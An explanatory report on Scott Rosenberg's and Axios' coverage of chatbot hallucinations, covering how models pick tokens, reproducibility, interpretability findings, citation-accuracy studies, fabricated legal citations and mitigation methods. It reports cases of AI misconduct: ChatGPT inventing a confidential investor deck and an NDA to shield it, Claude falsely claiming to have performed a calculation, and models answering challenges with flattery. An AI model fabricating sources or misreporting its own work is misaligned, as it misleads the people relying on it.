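# Scott Rosenberg on chatbot hallucinations and the reliability of generative AI

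## Who Scott Rosenberg is and why he says chatbots make things up

Scott Rosenberg (born 1959) is an American journalist and editor who ran technology coverage at the news site Axios from 2018 until late 2025. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought a public argument about generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. Chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on text to predict what comes next. A chatbot may cite a court case that doesn't exist, or give a wrong birthplace in the same tone as a correct one. Engineers and reporters call these inventions hallucinations, or sometimes confabulations. During Rosenberg's years there, Axios argued more than once that hallucinations result from the way the models work.

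Rosenberg was interested in errors long before chatbots. According to Talking Biz News, he co-founded the online magazine Salon in 1995 and became its first technology editor, then its managing editor. His book *Dreaming in Code*, which the encyclopedia entry *Scott Rosenberg (journalist)* dates to 2007, follows a team of programmers through three years and 4,732 bugs. In 2010 he founded MediaBugs, a site where readers could report mistakes in news stories and try to get them corrected. He then edited the environmental news site Grist, wrote for the technology magazine Backchannel, and joined Axios in March 2018. He announced his departure from Axios on his blog, Wordyard, on 1 December 2025, mostly blaming exhaustion and the grind of daily tech news. In a later Wordyard post, *Glaze builds an archive*, Rosenberg (2026) said he had written more than 600 articles at Axios and called himself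 largely a "gen-AI skeptic".

Axios analyses are short. Reporters write them for phone readers, in bullets under stock labels such as "Why it matters" and "Yes, but". Rosenberg told Owens, in *How Axios tries to create truly differentiated content*, that he would rather explain too much than assume knowledge readers lack, but the format leaves little room for evidence or detailed reasoning. It also makes authorship hard to trace. Rosenberg (2025) hosted the 3 July 2025 edition of Axios' AI newsletter, *AI+*, under his own name; it led with a ChatGPT answer describing an investor presentation that apparently never existed. The most important edition here, Axios' *AI+* (2024) for 24 June, thanks Rosenberg and Megan Morrone as editors but names no author for its lead item, "AI's Achilles heel". This report therefore attributes the argument that follows to Axios. Rosenberg helped edit the newsletter,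 and the argument fits his account of his own views, but that is not enough to quote its sentences as his.

### The argument of June 2024

The full article, Axios' *Making things up is AI's Achilles heel*, came out after Forbes and Wired had reported that Perplexity, an AI "answer engine", produced inaccuracies and garbled or uncredited rewrites of published work, and after Google's AI summaries had disappointed some users. Axios explained that a language model does not "know" anything and always guesses the next word by calculating how a sentence might best continue. Its errors are therefore "a fundamental part of how this technology works" rather than random bugs. Axios considered three remedies, expressed doubts about each, and wrote of the "inevitability" of the technology's fallibility. A year later, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) made the same causal claim and added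 that AI makers could do more about the problem but were putting speed and scale first.

Axios took the idea from two sources. The older is *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2022) published days after ChatGPT's release. They borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. They wrote that developers train language models to produce plausible text, and OpenAI itself acknowledged that the training contained no source of truth. Narayanan later told Angwin (2023), in *Decoding the Hype About AI*, that the phrase described the aim of the training and was not a moral judgment.

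Axios did not mention that, in the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that language models seem to pick up some ability to tell true from false as a by-product of learning to sound convincing. When researchers asked a model to grade its own proposed answers, it did far better than chance. Narayanan and Kapoor did not think the accuracy problem was necessarily hopeless.

The other source is "ChatGPT is bulls--t" (the dashes are Axios'), a paper that philosophers at the University of Glasgow published in June 2024. Its central term is indifference to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a student bluffing through an essay on a book he has not read may be right or wrong and does not care which. The philosophers call anything said with this indifference bullshit. It is "hard" if the speaker also means to mislead the audience about what he is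 up to, and "soft" if he does not.

They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind because it does not aim at truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that reads like a person's. The philosophers are more tentative about the hard kind, because it depends on whether one can ascribe intentions to software, which they admit is contested.

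They also object to the word "hallucination", which suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. A model perceives nothing, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, takes the same view and also warns that if people treat the program as an agent, they may stop blaming those who build or use it.

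By this definition, even a correct answer from ChatGPT is bullshit, because it was produced with the same indifference to truth. The Glasgow philosophers accept this. They also accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often the likely ones. Calling a model indifferent is therefore a claim about what it is for, and an indifferent model could be wrong one time in three or one time in ten thousand.

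### How a model picks the next word

"Guessing the next word" fairly summarizes a procedure with several steps. The software first cuts the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, which update each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a marker that ends the answer.

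The scores come from training. Developers give the model an enormous amount of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust its internal numbers so that the actual next token would have scored a little higher. The adjustment depends only on matching the text, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one, though the true one may appear more often.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, for example, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation with a chatbot. It continued with pickleball. Nothing in the prompt identifies a Michael Batkin, but sentences that start this way nearly always go on to name a sport, so the name of a sport gets a high score. Pickleball is a good prediction of how the text continues, but it is a fabrication if treated as an answer to a question.

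Developers then train the model further on conversations, rewarding helpful replies and, in some cases, admissions of ignorance. This training changes the scores a great deal but does not change the loop.

Temperature enters at the step where scores become probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

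where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token gets 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. At T = 0.5 each score doubles before the exponential and the gaps widen. At T = 2 each score halves and the gaps shrink.

| Temperature | Token A (score 2) | Token B (score 1) | Token C (score 0) |
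|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Rounding takes two of the rows to 101%.)

Axios described a low temperature as making a chatbot "dull but more reliable". That holds only when the most probable token is right. Suppose a chatbot is asked where somebody was born, and its most probable answer, A, is the wrong town, while B is the right one and C is another wrong one. At T = 1, about 24 users in 100 get the right answer. At T = 0.5, only 12 do. Near zero, all 100 get the same wrong town, and they lose the disagreement between answers that might have alerted them to the error. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes C and all the nonsense in a real vocabulary more probable. Temperature changes how consistently a model gives its most probable answer, but no setting can put B ahead of A. The ratio between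 their probabilities is exp((z_A − z_B)/T), which stays above 1 at every positive temperature as long as A has the higher score.

### Whether a model can give the same answer twice

Axios also claimed that model builders "can never guarantee" the same answer to the same question. The newsletter version leaves out that sentence, which is the weakest in the article.

Identical questions often produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the software should give the same answer each time because it always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Horace He tested this on a large open Qwen model in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which he wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared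 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so other people's traffic changes the rounding in one user's answer. Many engineers had instead blamed the thousands of calculations that a graphics chip runs in parallel, which they thought finished in an unpredictable order. He showed that this is mostly wrong, since the same chip gets exactly the same result when it repeats a matrix multiplication. The rounding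 differences usually have no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer builds on the changed word.

He rewrote the three operations responsible so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new operations were slower. A test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. The same month, LMSYS built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, as described in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Even the random draws at higher temperatures can repeat if the software starts its random-number generator from the same seed.

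So "never" was wrong, at least as a statement about what engineers can do. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips changes the answers. The effect was worst in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change all the steps that follow. A repeatable answer requires the same model, hardware, software and exact wording of the question. People who use an ordinary commercial chatbot control almost none of these conditions, so for them Axios' description of an unpredictable tool was accurate enough.

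Repeatability has little to do with truth. Where the Feynman answers diverged, both versions were correct, because Queens is part of New York City. With He's fix, a model that favours the wrong birthplace will give it every time.

### Whether a model knows anything

The claim that models "don't 'know' anything" is harder to test, because it depends heavily on what "know" means. Experiments can test one part of it, though. If a model only continues sentences, nothing inside it should distinguish a subject it has information about from one it doesn't.

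Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features switch others on or off. When the researchers asked the chatbot which sport Michael Batkin plays, it declined to answer. They found that it refuses by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever someone asks it a question. When the question concerns a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a different group of features representing known entities becomes active and suppresses the refusal, so the chatbot answers.

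The researchers then tested the mechanism by altering it, which gives better evidence than observing it. When they switched on the "known answer" features during a question about Batkin, the model quite consistently answered that he plays chess. When they damped the same features during the Jordan question, the model's answers sometimes became uncertain.

This explains at least some hallucinations more specifically than Axios does. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less familiar name, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had activated the "known" features weakly, but enough to block the refusal, even though the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers suppressed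 those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy as well.

Other experiments in the same work bear on the "next word" half of the argument. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Claude had already activated candidate words for its end, including "rabbit". When the researchers removed that concept, Claude ended the line with "habit". When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers swapped Texas for California, it answered Sacramento. Although the model outputs one token at a time, it can plan well ahead and combine separate facts when computing each token.

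These findings call for caution, partly because Anthropic was studying its own product. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model from 2024, now several generations old, and the method captures only a fraction of its computation even on short prompts. The interventions often had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity. If this account is right, switching on the "unknown name" features should have made the model refuse the Jordan question, but it did not. Anthropic also found a case that fits the Glasgow philosophers' argument. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. They themselves used Frankfurt's word, "bullshit", to describe this.

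Part of what this model calculates is a rough, unreliable signal of whether it has the answer, which undercuts the word "just" in Axios' phrase about "just calculating" how to continue a sentence. None of this settles whether a model knows things the way a person does.

### Errors without a bug

The core of Rosenberg's argument holds, and Anthropic agrees with it despite having a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. Basic training rewards a model for always guessing the next word, so the hard part is getting it not to hallucinate. No step in the process checks the sentence against the world. A developer can connect the model to outside documents or train it to decline more often, but there is no bug to fix that would make it produce only true sentences.

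The contrast between random bugs and a fundamental flaw is less convincing. The Karpathy error arose from ordinary operation, as one would expect from Axios' account. But it came from an identifiable group of features that responded too readily to a name, and the researchers could reverse it by turning those features down. Such a fault is a reasonable target for better training, even if nobody can promise to catch every instance.

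The article doesn't give enough support for its claim that hallucination is inevitable. The fact that a model guesses each word doesn't show that it must be wrong at any particular rate, or that it must guess when it could decline to answer. In 2024, Axios had only this mechanism to go on, and the mechanism alone implies a persistent tendency to fabricate, of unknown size. A statistical theory of hallucination published in 2025 tries to fill the gap.

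The point that has held up best is that a chatbot can state something false as fluently as something true, because the probability of a token depends on how well it fits. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected in 2022 that better models would make mistakes harder to spot, even for experts. In May 2026, some months after Rosenberg had left, Axios acknowledged in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) that AI tools might be hallucinating less. Its concern was now that the remaining errors are so polished that people used to correct answers may stop checking.

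## Invented facts and citations in search, law, finance and medicine

Axios's June 2024 article called unreliable answers a nuisance for someone who wants a recipe or a video recommendation, but far more serious in medicine, finance and law. That division is only approximate, since a bad recipe can make people ill and many legal questions are idle curiosity. The harm a mistake can do, and whether anyone notices it before acting, matter more than the field. Cooks usually taste their food and may notice a mistake that way, but a client whose lawyer cites a nonexistent case may not learn of the error until the judge discovers it.

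Professional work also combines many facts, so even a small error rate per fact can create a large chance of at least one error. If each of n facts has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a report with 30 facts and a 2% error rate, 0.98^30 is about 0.55, so the chance of at least one error is about 45%.

| Error rate per fact | Chance of at least one error in 30 facts |
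|---|---|
| 5% | 79% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

To bring that chance below 5%, the model would have to get no more than about one fact in 585 wrong. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster, because a chatbot that confuses two companies will get several facts wrong at once. With clustering, the average is still 0.6 errors per report, but fewer reports contain errors. In the extreme case, every fact is wrong in one report in fifty and the rest have no errors.

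### Search engines that cite their sources

Search was one of the industry's first uses for chatbots. On 3 May 2023, Axios' *Chat-based search flunks the "show your work" test* covered a Stanford study of how well they handled it, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). The researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four services that answer in prose with citations. The queries ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers paid 34 people to compare the answers with the cited pages.

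They found that, on average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision). An engine could get high recall by citing a large number of pages after every sentence, but its precision would be very low.

| Service | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|
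| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat rarely cited anything, which lowers the first average a lot. The other three average 65%. One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited was about Webb's first confirmation that an exoplanet existed.

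Axios wrote that roughly half of the tools' answers contained unsupported statements or inaccurate citations, but the study's figure is for sentences. The difference matters for the same reason as in the 30-fact report. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, while 50% to 90% of whole responses across seven models were not fully supported.

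The Stanford researchers also found that the services people rated as more useful had less precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. That figure rests on only four averages, one per service, but their explanation is plausible. Bing Chat often copied closely from its sources, which kept its citations accurate even when the copied text did not answer the question.

Liu and colleagues warn that a sentence may be false even when its citation supports it, or correct without such support. In May 2024, Google made AI Overviews, its machine-written summaries above the search results, the default for many US searches. According to Axios' *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes*, one summary recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza, apparently because of a Reddit post. If so, the model did not invent the advice, and a citation to the post would have passed the Stanford test even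 though the advice was wrong. Other summaries gave dangerous advice about rattlesnake bites and repeated the conspiracy theory that Barack Obama is Muslim. Google replied that the examples came mostly from very uncommon queries.

Wired's report on Perplexity's inaccuracies followed in June, and Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024) also cited it. Yet in the Stanford test, Perplexity had supported more of its sentences than any other service. Journalists and users picked these examples because they were striking, so the examples show that the failures happened but not how often.

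### Newer tests and their limits

In a much larger test, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April and got 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split these into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted 2.7%, conflicted with one another on 1.4%, and did not address 7.0%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

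An average overview contained about 13 claims, roughly 1.4 of them unsupported, and there was about one contradicted claim for every three overviews. Some of the 7.0% may be harmless. The researchers could not read posts on YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, which are among the sites Google cites most, and those posts may have supported some of the claims.

Part of the drop in unsupported text from 49% in 2023 to 11% in 2026 is surely real, but the studies measured different things. The Stanford team graded whole sentences against the citations inside them, whereas Xu and colleagues graded single claims against every page the overview cited, which is more lenient. About half of the queries in Xu and colleagues' study were about sports.

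The results of these tests go out of date quickly. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported in October 2025 that journalists had found a significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. But the full report by the EBU and BBC also showed that, in the BBC's own results, the share had fallen to 37% from 51% in an earlier round that year.

Newer models do not improve on every measure, however. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 factual searches for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model, but the share of correct answers that a reader could not confirm from the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes". *Evaluating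 Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) shows that a model can cite sources more often than another and still be less accurate. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and was accurate 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was accurate 93.7% of the time.

The lack of a human baseline is a harder problem. The Decoder points out that Oumi's test doesn't show whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, and the Stanford study has the same gap. Xu and colleagues did compare sources, and found that overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of results did (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). A fair test would give people the same queries, a normal search engine and a few minutes each, then mark both sets of answers blind. Until someone does that, it is hard to say that AI search is worse than what it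 replaced. The absolute error rate still matters to anyone deciding whether to act on an answer without checking it.

### An investor deck that apparently never existed

Axios' best example from finance is the investor presentation in Rosenberg's July 2025 newsletter. It comes from the experience of a colleague identified only as Ryan.

In late June, Ryan asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, for "Wealthfront IPO background". Wealthfront, an investment company, had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The chatbot returned a fairly thorough briefing that included 2024 revenue, a measure of profit and the number of funded accounts, all attributed to an internal investor deck.

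Ryan then asked about the deck. ChatGPT wrote that it was about 35 pages long and that Wealthfront's advisers had sent it to a small group of investors in early May. It wrote that one of those investors had shared the PDF "with me on background", under a non-disclosure agreement that prevented ChatGPT from sharing it. It also named two investment banks as lead advisers.

Axios could not verify that the deck existed. The figures differed significantly from earlier reporting, and sources said the two banks were not advising Wealthfront on the listing. When Ryan pressed the chatbot on how it could have received a confidential deck, it withdrew the story, writing that it had no inbox or relationships and that the paragraph about the deck was "pure conjecture on my part".

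Careful readers start by asking for the source, but here ChatGPT responded with a second, more elaborate fabrication, including a non-disclosure agreement that would explain why nobody could check. Its retraction is also somewhat suspect, because the same process generated it and a chatbot can just as easily withdraw a true statement under pressure. The retraction is believable because it fits what outsiders know about ChatGPT's access to files. The briefing also mixed the suspect numbers with genuine ones that Wealthfront had given to news organizations, so a reader who checked only a genuine number would have been wrongly reassured.

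Nobody lost money, as far as Axios reported. A single episode also reveals nothing about how often financial research goes wrong in this way.

### Court cases with hallucinated material

Law comes closer to having a count of these errors. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such incidents in April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled him on 23 November 2026 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

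The database counts decisions from courts and tribunals in dozens of countries. Charlotin includes a case if the court found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. This is usually an invented case, but some entries involve false quotations or real cases that a filing misrepresents. Charlotin also includes, as an exception, some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database omits fabrications that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

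Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Many get only a warning, but in April 2026 an Iowa appeals court treated a self-represented litigant's arguments as waived because the litigant had given no valid authority for them. Some cases involve professionals. A Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that relied on nonexistent authorities, and Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. Paid specialist products can also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before answering.

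The total has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. But in 2026 Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he had logged 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

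He may well be right about the trend. Legal professionals now use AI routinely, so if the number of bad filings is falling, the rate per use is probably falling faster. But the latest quarters may be incomplete. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, over 200 more than the December count, so Charlotin seems to have kept finding old cases. Late additions could erase much of the small decline from 462 to 376.

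### Health questions put to Google

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, for which physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. An answer gains points for content it should include and loses points for specific mistakes, such as 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Google showed AI Overviews for 96.4% of the questions. One program checked the overviews' statements against the cited pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the overviews against the physicians' schemes.

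On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the overviews passed, and in 94.9% of the emergency questions the overview sent the person to care with appropriate urgency. But for 2,065 questions the physicians had named particular inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one. One recommended blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% covers only questions where doctors had anticipated a specific mistake, so it is not an error rate for health searches in general. The overviews that made these mistakes were about 13% of all those the researchers graded, which is still a lot for a summary that appears above every other result.

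Omissions were the more common failure. The overviews earned only 38.2% of the available points, mostly because they left out things the physicians expected. The score is partly unfair to Google, since the scoring schemes were meant for longer chatbot answers.

After correcting for the checking program's strictness, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its cited pages advised. How well the citations supported an overview had no relation to its accuracy, and overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that the model writes the answer from what it learned in training and finds matching links afterwards. The study can't confirm this, but if it is true, the links are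 weak evidence that the answer came from those pages.

No doctors answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether a physician would have scored higher in the same 280 words or so. It compared AI with clinicians only on grading answers, where GPT-4.1's verdicts matched those of physicians slightly better than physicians matched one another (0.707 against 0.681 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). These figures also mean that doctors disagree quite often about whether an answer is good, which limits how precise any such score can be.

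### When errors become rare

Axios wrote in May 2026 that people used to correct answers may stop checking them. If so, a more accurate tool could let more errors through. For example, if a tool gets 10% of its answers wrong and users catch 80% of those errors, 2% of all answers are errors that users miss. If a better tool gets only 3% wrong but users catch just 20% of the errors, that share rises to 2.4%. These numbers are made up, and the better tool would let fewer errors through if its users caught more than a third of them. The argument therefore depends on how quickly users become less careful, and Axios had no measurement of that.

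Axios had evidence that checking takes a long time and that people skip it. The Stanford annotators needed about four minutes to assess one answer with citations. At that pace, a user who checks everything spends 40 minutes per error found if one answer in ten is wrong, and almost seven hours if it is one in a hundred. Few people will keep that up, and Axios noted that double-checking can use up the time the tool saved. It also cited a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that they failed to validate AI output mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors.

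A chatbot's tone offers little help in deciding what to check. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test in which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Arguing with the chatbot may not help either. Axios described a Harvard study in which consultants who challenged a model's mistakes got flattery and other persuasion instead of corrections.

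Human review of AI output can work when checking it is part of someone's job. In a Yale study that Axios cited in the same article, first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The drafts often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted, but the students' notes generally kept their quality. Courts have an even stronger check, because the opposing side gains by exposing a fake citation. Axios' worry about rare errors seems most justified for people who read health summaries on their phones, since they have neither safeguard.

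## Three ways to make chatbots more reliable

If people seldom check what a chatbot tells them, the companies that build it have to reduce the errors themselves. In its June 2024 article, Axios gave these companies three options and objected to each. They could make the tools more accurate, make them less confident, or market their made-up answers as a creative feature.

### Giving the model documents

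Most companies had chosen accuracy. Axios thought better data might help, as might training models to fill fewer gaps with made-up answers. It warned that nobody could guarantee success and that a chatbot that answered less readily would feel less useful.

One way to improve accuracy is retrieval, which gives the model documents to use when it answers. The software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and pastes them into the prompt. Other systems find passages with an ordinary keyword or web search instead. The model's weights stay the same, but it becomes much more likely to write sentences that agree with the passages.

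This can fail at three points. The search may fetch the wrong passage, because a page can closely match the wording of a question and still be outdated or not serious. A question about this year's tax allowance may bring up a nearly identical page from 2023, and Google's advice to put glue on pizza apparently came from a Reddit post. The model may also misread the right passage. According to Axios' *Cutting through the BS of AI* (2024), the most advanced chatbots at the time still hallucinated at rates of 2.5% to 5% when summarizing a document. Finally, the model may add a claim from its training and cite the passage for it, even though the passage doesn't contain that claim.

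Some companies add a filter that checks answers before users see them. Axios cited Amazon's cloud division, which says its Bedrock Guardrails can filter out more than 75% of hallucinated responses. If 100 of 1,000 responses contain a hallucination, removing 75 of them leaves 25 among 925, or about 2.7%. That is an improvement if the filter lets the good answers through. The 75% figure doesn't measure that, since even a filter that blocked every answer would catch all the hallucinations.

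*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, proposes reducing the risk of hallucinations with several layers of safeguards, a more modest goal than eliminating them. Retrieval suits that goal partly because it gives the system a reason to decline when no approved source answers the question.

### Measuring a chatbot's doubt

The second option was to have chatbots admit when they are unsure. Axios objected that the AI would first have to tell when it doesn't know, which was "proving an elusive goal". But a few days earlier, Axios' science newsletter had covered a method that partly does this, which Oxford researchers had just published in Nature. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree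 in meaning.

Axios illustrated the method with the question of where the Eiffel Tower is. Suppose a chatbot gives six replies: "It's Paris", "Paris", "France's capital Paris", "Rome", "It's Rome" and "Berlin". A second language model groups them by meaning, which gives three for Paris, two for Rome and one for Berlin. If p_c is the share of replies in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −sum_c p_c log2(p_c)

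With shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, H is about 1.46 bits. If all six replies had meant Paris, H would be zero. If the six replies are all phrased differently, a measure based on exact wording gives 2.58 bits in both cases, the maximum for six replies, because it counts each phrasing as a separate answer.

In the researchers' tests, semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure based on wording. Semantic entropy needs no retraining, but it takes five to ten times as much computing power as an ordinary exchange. Farquhar told Axios that the extra computing would be a problem for some applications and "totally worth it" for others.

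The method can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently. If the training text gave the wrong birthplace for someone, all the sampled answers may name the same wrong town, and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit and targeted only hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as wrong, which they call confabulations. Correct answers can also have high entropy, as when a model is asked to name any French city. High entropy is still a reason to check an answer, though low entropy is weaker evidence that the answer is true.

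Even an accurate measure of doubt is useful only if it is presented in a way that changes what users do. Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research and her colleagues showed people a fictional search engine's answers to medical questions. According to Axios, people who saw answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." had less confidence in them and agreed with them less often than people who saw no such warning. An impersonal version, "There is uncertainty but...", had a similar but statistically insignificant effect. Each person used the system only once, so the study can't show whether people would learn to ignore the warning.

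### Why training on text produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried to explain why models make false statements and why later training doesn't remove them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They opened by asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Semantic entropy would have caught this error, since the three answers disagree.

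The first half of their argument concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training on conversations. Kalai and colleagues show that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Their proof uses a model to classify statements as true or false. Half of the statements come from error-free text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, the test accepts a statement when the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it.

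Suppose the test wrongly accepts some fraction of the falsehoods. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must produce falsehoods at least that often. Now suppose the test wrongly rejects some fraction of the true statements. If the model's output matches the training text overall, about the same fraction of that output must consist of low-probability statements. True statements can account for little of it, because there are so few of them compared with the falsehoods, so most of it must be false. The pile is half true and half false, so the two fractions add up to twice the test's error rate. This gives

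model's error rate ≥ 2 × (test's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of true statements and δ measures how far the model's output departs from the text at the test's threshold.

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones, and the bound is low. Birthdays don't follow patterns, so if the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model has no basis for picking the right date over the 364 wrong ones.

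To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues used Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays many times, and 20% of those mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once. Then about 20% of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model that imitates the text will state birthdays for such people about as often, and nearly always get them wrong. It gets Einstein's birthday right because many pages repeat it.

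The exact theorem is weaker than the 20% rule suggests. It subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples, that term is almost 12 percentage points, which cuts a 20% floor to about 8%. With 100 million, it is about 1.5 points. The theorem also assumes random facts, each with a single way to state it. So although it explains one source of error well, it can't predict the error rate of a commercial chatbot.

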